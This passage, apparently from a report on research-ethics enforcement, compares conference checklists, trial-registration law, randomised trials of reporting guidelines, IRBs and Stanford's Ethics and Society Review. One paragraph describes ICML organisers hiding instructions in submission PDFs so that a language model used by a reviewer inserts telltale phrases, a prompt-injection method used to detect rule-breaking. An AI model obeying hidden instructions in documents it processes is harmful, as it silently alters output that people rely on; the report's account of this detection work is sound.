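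The journals were less thorough about checking what the registry entries contained. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 published trials. Investigators had registered only 45.5% of them adequately, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. In 31% of those, the main outcome in the article differed from the one in the registry. An editor can easily see whether a manuscript has a registration number, but has to compare the manuscript with the registry entry to notice a changed outcome. Conferences face the same problem with false checklist answers.

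### The law on posting trial results

In 2007 the United States Congress went further than the journals by requiring the sponsors of most trials of drugs and devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the main data. The law let the FDA fine sponsors who ignored a formal notice up to $10,000 a day, and the limit has since risen with inflation. On paper, this is a far heavier penalty than losing a publication.

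*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials that were due to report results under regulations that took effect in 2017. Sponsors posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and had posted results for 63.8% by September 2019. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. By 2024 it had sent only a handful and had not fined anyone.

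Breaches of this law are easy to find. The public registry shows when each trial ended and whether it has results, so DeVito and colleagues could identify late trials with a computer program. But to penalize a sponsor, the FDA has to single it out, send warnings and be ready to defend a fine, and it can do nothing without holding up any decision of its own. A journal editor has to decide on every manuscript anyway, and can reject one with a short letter. A large fine that hardly anyone expects to pay may well have less effect than a modest penalty that editors apply routinely.

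### What conferences do enforce

Conferences enforce a rule when they can check compliance and have given somebody the job of checking. USENIX's policy on code and data meets both conditions, since a committee member can check compliance just by opening a link. USENIX told authors with accepted 2025 papers that it would withdraw the acceptance if they claimed to have code or data and a committee could not find it. In egregious cases, such as breaking a promise to share, it could bar them from submitting again. For 2026, USENIX said it would reject accepted papers whose authors withheld their materials without a satisfactory reason. The organisers kept this policy for 2027 in the same call that made the ethics appendix optional.

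Authors have much less room to put off sharing their files under the USENIX policy than they did under the unenforced code policy at NeurIPS 2019, because they cannot publish the paper until someone has checked that the files are available. They may still withhold material for licensing or safety reasons if they explain why.

ICML enforced a peer-review rule on a large scale in 2026. Authors had to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer for each paper they submitted. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explained in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers could make broad use of language models only where a paper's authors had agreed to it, and that reviewers who failed in their duties could have all their own papers rejected. Some reviewers who had to work without a language model used one anyway. The organisers caught them by hiding instructions in the PDFs that a person would not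 notice but that led a language model to put particular phrases in the review. They then rejected the 497 papers connected to these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

In 2021, by comparison, NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper in 9,122 on ethical grounds. The ICML organisers had a test that produced strong evidence with little effort, so they were not necessarily more determined. The test probably missed many offenders, because it would not have caught a reviewer who asked a model for ideas but wrote the review in their own words. Co-authors who had done nothing wrong lost their papers along with the reviewer, so ICML was willing to accept a good deal of unfairness to protect its review process.

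Other conferences have threatened or imposed similar penalties. At NeurIPS 2025, authors who had not finished reviewing other people's papers could not see the reviews of their own, and grossly negligent reviewers risked having their papers rejected (Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*). ACL desk-rejected papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited works that do not exist. Software flagged suspicious references, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed each one.

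All these offences damage the conference itself, through bad reviews or unreliable proceedings, and the organisers notice. People outside the field who are harmed by research may never learn which paper was involved, and they cannot complain through the review system. This is probably as important as the difficulty of proof in explaining why conferences punish careless reviewers more readily than authors who release a model carelessly.

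But some duties towards outsiders could become as easy to check as a link to code. Two of Hantke and colleagues' senior interviewees suggested that authors submit their ethics board's documents with the paper. An author who now ticks Yes to a question about approval would have to produce a dated letter, and could lie only by forging one. Conferences could also do more random checks, as another interviewee proposed for ethics committees. If organisers closely examined 2% of papers, including data licences and payments to annotators, they would read about 500 papers at a conference the size of ICML. Every author would then face some risk of being caught, which is more than most face now.

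### What strict rules cost

Rejection for a missing section does the most harm to people who do not know a conference's customs. ACL Rolling Review acknowledges that too many authors lose a submission over minor issues they could easily have fixed, and it wrote a list of common problems especially for first-time submitters. A student working alone is less likely to notice a changed requirement than a large laboratory, which usually has someone who read last year's call. Rejection also delays publication, which matters more to a student who needs the paper to graduate. A team rejected in the first round of USENIX Security 2025 had to wait at least 20 weeks for that conference's next deadline.

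These rejections do not single out risky research either. Chairs reject a harmless cryptography paper that lacks an ethics section but send a reckless paper on to review if it has a page of reassuring text. The fall in rejections between the two USENIX rounds suggests that authors soon learn what the chairs look for, and some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees admitted to meeting the rule with copied or machine-written text. Stricter rules about headings and position will make such text look more like the work of a careful team, so reviewers will find it harder to tell which authors have thought about their project.

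The threat of penalties led some researchers to take ethics more seriously. One laboratory wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) to improve its own research process and to help others prepare submissions to USENIX Security. It includes worked examples from the laboratory's papers and advice on using the analysis while planning a project. A team that follows it will identify the people at risk while it can still change the experiment. Nobody has counted how many teams responded this way and how many just added a paragraph to their papers.

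A conference could reduce the harm to newcomers by letting authors add a missing section instead of rejecting their paper. The submission site could refuse incomplete files, or the chairs could give authors 48 hours to add the section, as ACL Rolling Review does for its checklist. The conference would still get the text, and no one would lose months because of an omission. It could then reserve rejection for authors who lied about their work or harmed people in doing it. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees broadly supported rejecting such papers as a last resort, even when the results were impressive. They also pointed out that a team can still report a security flaw to the manufacturer during review, but cannot undo poor treatment of a study's participants.

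## What trials of reporting checklists in medical and animal research found

Medical and animal researchers began using checklists before AI conferences did, and several groups have tested them in randomised trials, which AI checklists still lack. When a journal asked authors for a checklist but did not verify it, their papers were barely more complete than other papers. Reminding reviewers of the most important items also made no clear difference. The biggest gain came in a small trial where someone compared each manuscript with the guideline and told the authors exactly what was missing.

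### CONSORT and ARRIVE

A reporting guideline lists the minimum that a paper on a certain kind of study must contain. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) covers trials that randomly assign patients to treatments. It first appeared in 1996 and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* opens with a remark by the statistician Douglas Altman that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". The 2010 version has 25 items and a diagram showing how many patients entered the trial, dropped out and were counted in the results. Separate extensions cover less common designs.

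One item covers how the researchers concealed the allocation, meaning how they kept the staff who enrolled patients from knowing which treatment came next. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get a placebo might hold back someone who is very ill, and the two groups would then no longer be comparable. In a sample of 616 trials from 2006, 75% of the papers did not describe the method of concealment (cited in Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016, *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*).

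ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) is the equivalent for experiments on live animals. A British centre that works to reduce the use of animals in research coordinated the first version, published in 2010. Its 20 items cover the species, the housing, how the researchers chose the number of animals, and whether they assigned animals to groups at random. They also cover blinding, meaning that the person measuring the results does not know which animals were treated.

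### Endorsing a guideline, requesting the checklist and checking it

A journal *endorses* a guideline by recommending it in its instructions to authors. It *requests the checklist* if authors must send in a completed form, usually with the page number for each item. It *checks* the form if an editor, a reviewer or a staff member compares it with the manuscript. These steps take very different amounts of work, but Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert (2024) point out in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* that researchers have often not distinguished between them. Journals vary widely in what they ask for. Only six of the 43 journals surveyed for *Family medicine journals’ endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* required authors to follow CONSORT.

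By these definitions, NeurIPS and the ACL conferences request a checklist and largely leave the checking to reviewers.

### Why comparisons between journals are inconclusive

Most research on endorsement compares papers in journals that endorse a reporting guideline with papers in journals that don't, or papers published before and after a journal endorsed it. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Papers in endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures, five of them by a statistically significant margin. They were 1.81 times as likely to describe how the researchers concealed the treatment allocation (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

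None of these evaluations used random assignment. Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that do may also edit more heavily or attract teams with a statistician. One early study compared three journals that had adopted CONSORT (the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*) with one that had not, the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Reports improved more at the three adopters, but because the comparison group was a single journal, anything peculiar to that journal could explain the difference.

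Reporting also improves over time for other reasons. Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018), in *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, scored how fully 236 papers from before and after ARRIVE appeared reported items on animal welfare, anaesthesia and pain relief. The share of fully reported items rose from 55.3% in 2009 to 60.5% in 2015 in journals that supported the guideline, and from 51.8% to 60.2% in journals that did not. The rise in the supporting journals therefore can't simply be credited to ARRIVE.

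When a journal endorses a reporting guideline, far more authors mention it, but their papers may not report much more of what it asks for. *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* compares two journals that endorsed reporting guidelines for animal research with two that did not. In the endorsing journals, 59% of papers named a guideline, against 0.8% in the others, yet most of the details that the guidelines ask for were no more common. The endorsing journals supplied only 41 papers, so the comparison could have missed moderate improvements. Wang and colleagues also cite a systematic review of nine guidelines that could not establish whether endorsement makes papers more complete.

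### Asking authors for the ARRIVE checklist

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested the effect of requesting a completed ARRIVE checklist at *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal that already encouraged authors to follow ARRIVE. Between March and June 2015, they randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments into two groups. The journal emailed authors in one group, telling them to complete the checklist, with page numbers, before their manuscript could proceed. It handled the other manuscripts as usual. Neither authors nor reviewers knew about the trial, and nobody checked the completed checklists against the manuscripts.

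The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. The abstract's total of 762 must be a misprint, because the two groups add up to 672. Trained assessors scored each accepted paper on 38 sub-items of the guideline without knowing which group it came from.

The trial's main outcome was full compliance with all 38 sub-items. No paper in either group came close, so this measure was too strict to be very informative. The median paper satisfied 36.8% of the relevant sub-items in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group.

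After correcting for the number of comparisons, Hair and colleagues found a significant improvement on only one sub-item, husbandry, which covers details such as food, water, temperature and hours of light. In the checklist group, 246 of 332 papers (74.1%) gave these details, compared with 177 of 340 control papers (52.1%), a difference of 22 percentage points with a margin of error of about seven points.

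Asking for the checklist probably had a small effect on many of the sub-items. The checklist group did better than the control group on 29 of the 38, worse on six and equally well on three. The average gain was about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly one more complete sub-item per paper. Hair and colleagues had planned the trial to detect large increases, such as from 30% to 50%, so they would usually have missed a gain of a few points on any one sub-item.

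Hair and colleagues also looked separately at four measures that protect an experiment against bias. In the checklist group, 41.5% of papers reported whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% in the control group. A calculation of how many animals the experiment needed appeared in 7.6% of papers in the checklist group and 3.5% in the control group. Reporting of blinding (19.2% and 18.8%) and of excluded animals barely differed between the groups. These comparisons were exploratory, so the gain for random assignment is only a promising sign.

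The request also slowed the journal down. The median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office rose from six days to nine.

### Checklists that do not match the paper

Authors can fill in a checklist's page numbers without changing the manuscript. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) examined the accuracy of such forms in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, using 12 randomly chosen trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed an extension of CONSORT, for example because the researchers had randomised patients in groups, but all six teams had submitted the standard form. Blanco and colleagues compared the other six checklists with the papers on six important items, and only one checklist matched its paper on all of them.

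In one paper, the authors claimed to have explained how they concealed the allocation. They wrote that they made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked one blindly. This does not tell readers how they kept the assignment hidden until the participant began, or whether they could have drawn again if they disliked the result. The authors probably thought they had answered the question, and a reviewer who saw only the page number on the form would have thought so too.

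Twelve papers are too few to give a reliable error rate. But journals required these forms and still published them with the mistakes in them, alongside the papers. The contradictory answers at EMNLP 2025 also went uncorrected.

### Better forms and earlier help

Authors might do better with a checklist that fits their study. Hopewell and colleagues built WebCONSORT, a website that combined the main CONSORT checklist with the relevant extensions into a single list for each trial. Authors at 46 journals used the site while revising their manuscripts, and it randomly gave them either the customised checklist and a tool for drawing the flow diagram, or the diagram tool alone.

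Papers in the checklist group reported 51% of the selected items, compared with 47% in the control group, a difference of four points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). The tool therefore very probably fell short of the 15-point improvement its designers hoped for. Nearly a quarter of authors chose a wrong checklist extension or overlooked one they needed.

Hopewell and colleagues had to exclude 127 of the 324 manuscripts the site had randomised, mostly because they were not reports of randomised trials. *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results* (Cobo and González, 2016) notes that editorial staff had selected these manuscripts despite clear instructions. A more elaborate checklist will do little good if neither editors nor authors can tell whether it applies.

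Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tried to reach authors earlier, while they were still writing. They sent one group a Word template with a reporting guideline's items under each heading, and the other group a recommendation to use the guideline. Of the 130 authors they randomised, only 37 provided a manuscript that could be analysed. The template group fully reported 57% of the items and the other group 50%, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 18.4), but the trial was too small to show whether help at the writing stage works.

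Struthers and colleagues describe a more controlled experiment that had a better result. In an organised session, students wrote up parts of a trial from its published protocol, and COBWEB, a writing aid based on CONSORT, made their reports more complete. However, the students had nothing else to do during the session, unlike an author with a deadline.

### Reminding reviewers

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials at medical journals. In each, the editorial office emailed the reviewers of a randomly chosen half of the manuscripts a list of ten important items that authors often report badly. The email briefly explained each item and told reviewers to ask the authors for anything missing. The first trial, at seven journals, covered papers reporting trial results and used items from CONSORT, the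 guideline for such papers. The second, at *BMJ Open*, covered protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial, and used items from SPIRIT, the guideline for protocols.

Speich and colleagues randomised 755 manuscripts and assessed the 421 that the journals published. In the CONSORT trial, papers whose reviewers had received the reminder reported 69.3% of the ten items adequately, compared with 66.6% for other papers, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). In the SPIRIT trial, the difference was 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3). The results make an improvement of one item in ten unlikely, but smaller gains are still possible.

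The reminder took little effort to provide, and reviewers could easily ignore it. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which suggesting that reviewers use a guideline had no significant effect, but adding a statistician as an extra reviewer improved the manuscripts. An expert appointed to review the methods can presumably focus on them more than a reviewer who must also judge whether the work is new and important.

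### Telling authors what is missing

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested an editorial check of CONSORT checklists at *BMJ Open*. They randomised 24 manuscripts on clinical trials, 12 to the check and 12 to ordinary peer review. Authors in both groups had already submitted a completed checklist, so the trial isolated the effect of checking it.

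David Blanco, a doctoral student who knew the guideline well, used the authors' checklists to look up eight core items in each manuscript. He then wrote a report asking for any missing information and giving an example of good wording. For instance, if the authors had written only that their trial was "double-blind", he asked them to say who had been unaware of the treatment. The editor sent this report to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

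Although the manuscripts came with completed checklists, they adequately reported an average of only about 4.6 of the eight items before peer review. After peer review, the average was 7.01 in the group that Blanco had checked and 5.68 in the control group. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference between the groups was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58).

The journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts, three from each group, so their authors never submitted revisions. Blanco and colleagues gave each of these papers a final score of eight minus its starting score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported paper is a kind of editorial success. This rule is strange because a paper that began with two items gets a final score of six. But the result does not depend on it, since the gain was larger, at 1.75 items, among the 18 papers that authors revised. Six of the nine checked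 papers reached the maximum score, while the only control paper with that score had started with it.

The effect disappears only if the three rejected papers in the checked group would not have improved at all and the three in the control group would have improved to a perfect score. This is hard to believe, since no revised control paper did so. The more serious limitation is that one enthusiast did all the checking at one journal.

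The trials are easier to compare if all the gains are in percentage points.

| Who acts | What the trial tested | Papers analysed | Gain in completeness (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Request for an ARRIVE checklist (Hair and colleagues) | 672 | 2.7 (difference in medians) |
| Authors | Customised CONSORT checklist (Hopewell and colleagues) | 197 | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Authors | Writing template (Struthers and colleagues) | 37 | 6.9 (−4.6 to 18.4) |
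| Reviewers | Reminder of ten CONSORT items (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Reviewers | Reminder of ten SPIRIT items (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Editors, through a specialist | Check of eight CONSORT items with specific requests (Blanco and colleagues) | 24, six with assigned scores | 18 (4 to 32) |

The estimate for the editorial check is by far the largest, but it is also among the least precise. Its range overlaps with the range for the customised checklist, so the check may have done no better. The trials also used different guidelines and different sets of items. Even so, it makes sense that the editorial check would have the largest effect, because only the authors in that trial received a list of the specific faults in their own manuscript.

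### *Nature*'s life-sciences checklist

In May 2013, *Nature* and its sister journals began requiring authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist while revising their papers. Editors worked closely with authors to complete it. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (Macleod and colleagues, 2019) compared papers from before and after the change, and matched them with papers on similar topics in other journals.

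The study checked whether papers on animal experiments dealt with four things: random assignment, blinding, a sample size calculation, and the exclusion of animals from the analysis. In the *Nature* journals, none of 203 papers dealt with all four before the change, and 31 of 189 (16.4%) did afterwards. In the other journals, one of 164 did before and one of 189 afterwards. The study was not randomised, but a general trend towards better reporting would have shown up in the other journals too.

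Authors could satisfy the checklist by stating that they had not taken a precaution, and many did. After the change, 42 of 184 papers reported blinding, up from eight of 198, and another 73 stated that the researchers had not used it. Twenty-seven papers included a sample size calculation, and 90 acknowledged that there was none. These admissions let readers treat unblinded results with more caution, but they did not make the experiments more reliable.

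Even the rise in reported blinding, from 4% to 23%, is weak evidence that researchers changed their methods. Authors received the checklist at the revision stage, when most of the experiments were finished and could no longer be blinded. Some may have added blinded experiments during revision, but many others had probably already used blinding and would not have mentioned it without the checklist.

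The checklist didn't improve reporting on every item it covered. It asked about custom computer code, but about a fifth of relevant papers supplied code both before the change (three of 14) and afterwards (five of 24). More than a decade later, *The male default prevails in biomedical research*, an analysis of papers that *Nature* published in 2025, finds that authors still don't consistently report the sex of their subjects, even though the journal requires a reporting summary.

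### What carries over to AI conferences

The request at *PLOS ONE* closely resembles what AI conferences do, since authors had to say where each piece of information was and nobody checked their answers. The main difference is that *PLOS ONE* let a manuscript through if its authors ignored two requests, whereas NeurIPS rejects a paper without a checklist. That difference probably matters little, because 301 of the 332 teams in the checklist group sent in the form, and their papers scored about the same as the group as a whole. A threat of rejection would have produced a few more forms without improving those 301 papers.

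However, these trials could have missed slower effects, such as changes in a field where everyone expects the same questions for a decade. An author at *PLOS ONE* received the checklist after writing the manuscript, while NeurIPS authors find the questions in the template and see them again every year. ARRIVE was also five years old at the time of the trial, and authors in the control group may already have used it, so the trial measured only the effect of one more request.

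The evidence applies best to AI checklist questions that ask for facts. Researchers know what they fed their mice and at what temperature they kept them, so a reminder is enough to get those details into the paper. The husbandry result closely resembles the rise in reporting of computing hardware at NeurIPS, and it supports the view that the NeurIPS checklist caused some of that rise.

Reporting of ethical approval has also improved. Baker, Lidster and colleagues (2014), in *Two Years Later*, credit journals with making a statement of approval standard practice. Leung and colleagues' figures suggest that ARRIVE contributed little to the improvement, because the share of papers with an ethical statement rose from 37% to 82% in journals that did not support the guideline. An author can write such a statement in one sentence, and a journal can see at once if it is missing. AI conferences could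 expect similar success with their question about review boards, though more statements of approval would not show that teams treated their participants better.

A question about harm to society is much harder to check than a factual item, because the answer is a forecast. Even on factual items, the two trained assessors in Hair and colleagues' study did not always agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.90 on whether the title named the species, but slightly below zero on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis, such as an animal or a cage. People would probably disagree more about whether a team had discussed the important risks of an image generator. A checker would have to think of a risk that the team had overlooked, whereas Blanco only had to ask for a missing fact. The ethics reviewers at NeurIPS and ACL already attempt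 this for the few papers that somebody flags.

An editorial check also takes time. Blanco took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript to check eight items. At that rate, checking every submission to NeurIPS in 2024 would have taken about 25,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. Checking only the papers ICML accepted in 2026 would take 9,500 hours. Struthers and colleagues had two experts assess every manuscript, who needed at least another hour on average to settle their disagreements.

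A language model could do much of this work cheaply, but no randomised trial of automated checking against CONSORT or ARRIVE seems to have appeared yet. The obvious risk is that the model would raise too many objections, as the NeurIPS checklist assistant did in 2024. Conferences could run a trial themselves by having a model check every accepted paper for a few factual items, having a person confirm what was missing, and asking a random half of the authors to add it. The final versions would show within weeks whether the requests had worked. Most conferences have no second round of review where they could insist on changes, so they would have to make the additions a condition of acceptance.

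Such a trial would still measure only reporting, like all the trials described here. Their assessors read manuscripts but didn't visit laboratories or follow teams to their next projects. Hair and colleagues mention evidence that animal researchers who don't mention precautions against bias when they apply for permission to do an experiment also tend to omit them from the paper. Asking for a checklist at submission may therefore be too late, and Hair and colleagues point to PREPARE, guidelines for planning animal experiments that, like trial registration, apply before the work starts.

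## Whether review before a project starts changes the research

Someone who reads a research plan before the work begins can ask the team to drop an experiment or recruit different people, which a conference reviewer can seldom do. Two such systems are relevant to AI research. Institutional review boards (IRBs) have judged studies on human participants in the United States since the 1970s, and since 2020 Stanford University has made some of its AI researchers address the social risks of a project before they receive a grant. Researchers change their plans in response to both, but it is much less clear whether the changes prevent harm. Hardly anyone has tried to measure whether IRBs make participants safer, and the evidence on Stanford's scheme comes mostly from the people who took part in it.

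### What an IRB can refuse or alter

In 1972, a news report revealed that the US Public Health Service had left Black men with syphilis without penicillin for nearly thirty years in a study at Tuskegee. Two years later, Congress passed a law requiring any institution that wanted federal health funding for research on people to set up an institutional review board (IRB) to review that research. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office, counts about 2,300 boards that review federally supported or regulated research, most of them at universities.

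A board has at least five members from varied backgrounds. Researchers send it their protocol (the detailed plan of the study) and the consent form for participants. If the study carries more risk than daily life or a routine medical examination, a majority of the members, including at least one who is not a scientist, must meet to discuss it. For many low-risk studies, one experienced member can do the review alone. The board can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it, and researchers may not enrol anyone until it approves. It reviews the riskier studies again at least once a year.

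Before approving a study, a board must establish that it meets the federal rules known as the Common Rule. Under eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, researchers must minimise the risks to participants, and the remaining risks must be reasonable given the likely benefits. Researchers must also select participants fairly, obtain informed consent and protect privacy. If a team wanted to test a chatbot on anxious students, for example, a board could require the team to have a counsellor available or to exclude students in crisis. It could also reject the plan before any student took part.

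### Why most machine learning research never reaches a board

The Common Rule covers research on a "human subject", which it defines as a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information, either by interacting with the person or by using identifiable private information. Machine learning research can fall outside this definition in several ways.

Many AI projects study an algorithm rather than a person. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that review boards such as Stanford's don't count this as research on human subjects. Even when researchers interact with paid data labellers, a board may decide that the labellers are not subjects of the study if the team wants to learn about its model.

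Other teams use data that anyone can see. Under an older wording of the rule on FindLaw, private information includes information that a person gave for a specific purpose and "can reasonably expect will not be made public", such as a medical record. A public post or photograph usually doesn't count as private under that definition. Its author may still object to its use in a training set, and Bernstein and colleagues note that people can sometimes be identified from supposedly anonymous data.

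Boards must also leave aside the harms that critics of AI worry about most. Under the approval criteria, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A federal guidebook for boards, kept online by Louisiana State University, gives the example of memory research that lets advertisers encourage harmful habits. A board reviewing a study of face recognition can therefore ask how the team will store its volunteers' photographs, but not how police might use the finished system.

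Whether a project needs review also depends on who funds it. The federal rules mainly cover government-supported research and studies of products such as drugs and medical devices. They generally don't require a company to submit its own chatbot experiments to a review board.

Even where a board has jurisdiction, its members may not understand the technology. Hantke and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that blamed boards' lack of technical expertise for problems in computer security, using a project called Encore as one of its cases. The Encore researchers studied internet censorship by having thousands of people's browsers around the world test whether websites were accessible, without telling those people. Critics feared for users living under repressive governments. The browsers had already run these tests by the time the paper reached SIGCOMM, a networking conference. Prunkl and colleagues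 recount that its programme committee debated the paper at length in 2015 and then published it with a statement about the ethical controversy.

### What boards ask researchers to change

The best description of review panels at work comes from Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 protocol reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, as *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports.

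The panels discussed some of their other duties less often. Where a study carried more than minimal risk, they did not address ways of reducing the risk in 21% of reviews. They did not compare risks with benefits in half of reviews. When researchers had excluded some group of people without explaining why, the panel did not discuss the exclusion 60% of the time. This doesn't prove neglect, since members may have read the protocol beforehand and found nothing to argue about. But it would be surprising if consent forms needed work so much more often than everything else. They may get more attention because, like checklist answers, they are easy to edit line by line.

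Panels also often asked researchers to change the design of the study. *Reimagining Human Research Protections* criticises them for this, because design is usually considered outside a board's mission. The criticism goes too far, since the approval criteria require boards to minimise risk through procedures "consistent with sound research design". These requests are the most important finding on whether review can affect conduct, because a researcher who recruits different people or drops a procedure has changed the study itself. Few of the AI researchers covered by studies of checklists and impact statements are known to have done this.

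However, *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a 2011 review, finds that boards given identical protocols sometimes wanted different and even competing revisions. At most one of two competing revisions can protect people better, so the number of revisions is weak evidence of how well boards protect them. Technical reviewers at NeurIPS were similarly inconsistent when they flagged papers, but an IRB's inconsistency can delay a study or change what happens to a patient.

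### Whether participants are safer

Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, and Lura Abbott looked for evidence of this in a 2011 systematic review. Grady told CenterWatch that of 45 studies from the previous two or three decades, "none even attempted to measure" how effective boards were. The studies covered topics such as how boards are organised and reach decisions. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, examined 198 articles and noted that researchers still had no agreed criteria for judging ethics review. GAO found the same gap in 2023.

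The federal agencies that oversee review boards check whether the boards follow the rules, but not often. The Office for Human Research Protections inspected an average of seven boards a year between 2010 and 2021, while more than 1,600 organisations ran boards that reviewed research it oversees. At that rate, inspecting them all would take over two centuries. The Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 inspections a year. Neither agency has assessed whether the boards protect research participants, although federal bodies have recommended doing so since 1998.

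GAO reported a worrying test in 2009. Its investigators made up a medical device and contacted three independent boards, meaning boards with no ties to an institution that conducts research. One board approved the study and later closed. Three boards are too few to estimate an error rate, and GAO was looking for weaknesses, so the result can't be projected onto university boards. But independent boards have become more important since then. The share of research on certain investigational drugs that they reviewed rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

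GAO explains that nobody has a better measure because it is hard to tell whether an injury was prevented by the board or by another safeguard, such as the sponsor, the research institution or the investigators. Officials considered a central database of adverse events, the medical problems that participants suffer during a study, but left it out of the revised Common Rule after many commenters doubted that such data would be valid.

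That was a missed opportunity, because the same revision exempted more types of research from review. With good records of harm, investigators could have compared newly exempt studies with similar ones reviewed a few years earlier. The comparison would have covered only low-risk studies, where injuries are rare, but it would have been better than anything available now.

A more practical idea on GAO's list is to send boards mock protocols with known ethical problems and count how many of the problems they find. This would measure detection rather than safety, but it would still be much better than counting edits to consent forms. An AI conference could test its ethics reviewers the same way.

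### Delay, paperwork and deterrence

Critics of IRBs say that the boards slow research down and care more about documents than about people. *Burdens on Research* concludes that review is a burden but finds too little evidence to estimate how large. The burden was clearest in research at several sites, where each local board reviewed the same study. Since 2020, federal rules have required a single board for most federally funded research of this kind, which removes some duplication. The complaint about paperwork fits the observations of Lidz and colleagues reasonably well, although reading a consent form can also lead a patient to decline to take part.

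Defenders can answer that a board has its main effect before it meets. An investigator who expects questions about deceiving participants may drop the deception from the plan. The board then approves the protocol without comment, and a study of its decisions would find no effect. This is plausible, and it would apply especially to the worst projects, which nobody would dare to submit. But it is nearly impossible to check without knowing what investigators would have planned if there were no board. Prunkl and colleagues cite several surveys in which people generally regarded IRBs as useful and necessary, but these surveys are better evidence of the boards' legitimacy than of their results.

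Review boards can, and often do, change studies before anyone takes part. This does not show that a similar board for AI would make the public safer, particularly because harms to society are harder to foresee and count than injuries in a clinical trial.

### How Stanford's Ethics and Society Review works

Bernstein and colleagues created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to cover the harms that an institutional review board (IRB) must ignore. They tied it to research grants because university researchers can do most AI work without an IRB's approval but usually need funding. In Stanford University's *Q&A*, Margaret Levi, one of the founders, called it "more of a collaborative than a compliance model". But it still relies on compulsion, because researchers who win a grant receive no money until the process is complete.

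Applicants for a grant from Stanford's AI institute attach a statement, typically about a page long, to their proposal. They describe the project's risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also give principles for reducing those risks and explain how they applied them in designing the study. The organisers added this second part after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

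The institute selects proposals on scientific merit and sends only those it wants to fund to the ESR. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a complementary field. Members of the first panels came from departments including computer science, anthropology and philosophy. Each reader rates their concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments, and the panel meets to discuss the hardest cases. All applicants receive the comments, and some must reply. The exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, recommends against funding. The institute makes the final decision.

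In its first year the ESR handled 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel required a reply from all six large projects and from ten of the seed projects (29%), and three of the ten went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41. Discussion may have solved the problems, or the panel may have been reluctant to block colleagues whose proposals had already succeeded on merit.

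### What the panel obtained from three projects

A team planning AI tutors for schools had written that its tools would help teachers, not replace them. The panel asked how the design would ensure this. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present and testing whether the system worked for different groups of students. They also put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of making the data representative. These were all decisions about the research itself that the team could still make easily at that stage.

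Review led to less change in the second project. A team developing software to analyse satellite and similar images for environmental purposes acknowledged that authoritarian states could use it for surveillance, but argued that these states already had other ways to do this. The team promised to restrict its own models to sustainability uses. The panel objected that naming a misuse "does not carry teeth", but did not require a reply.

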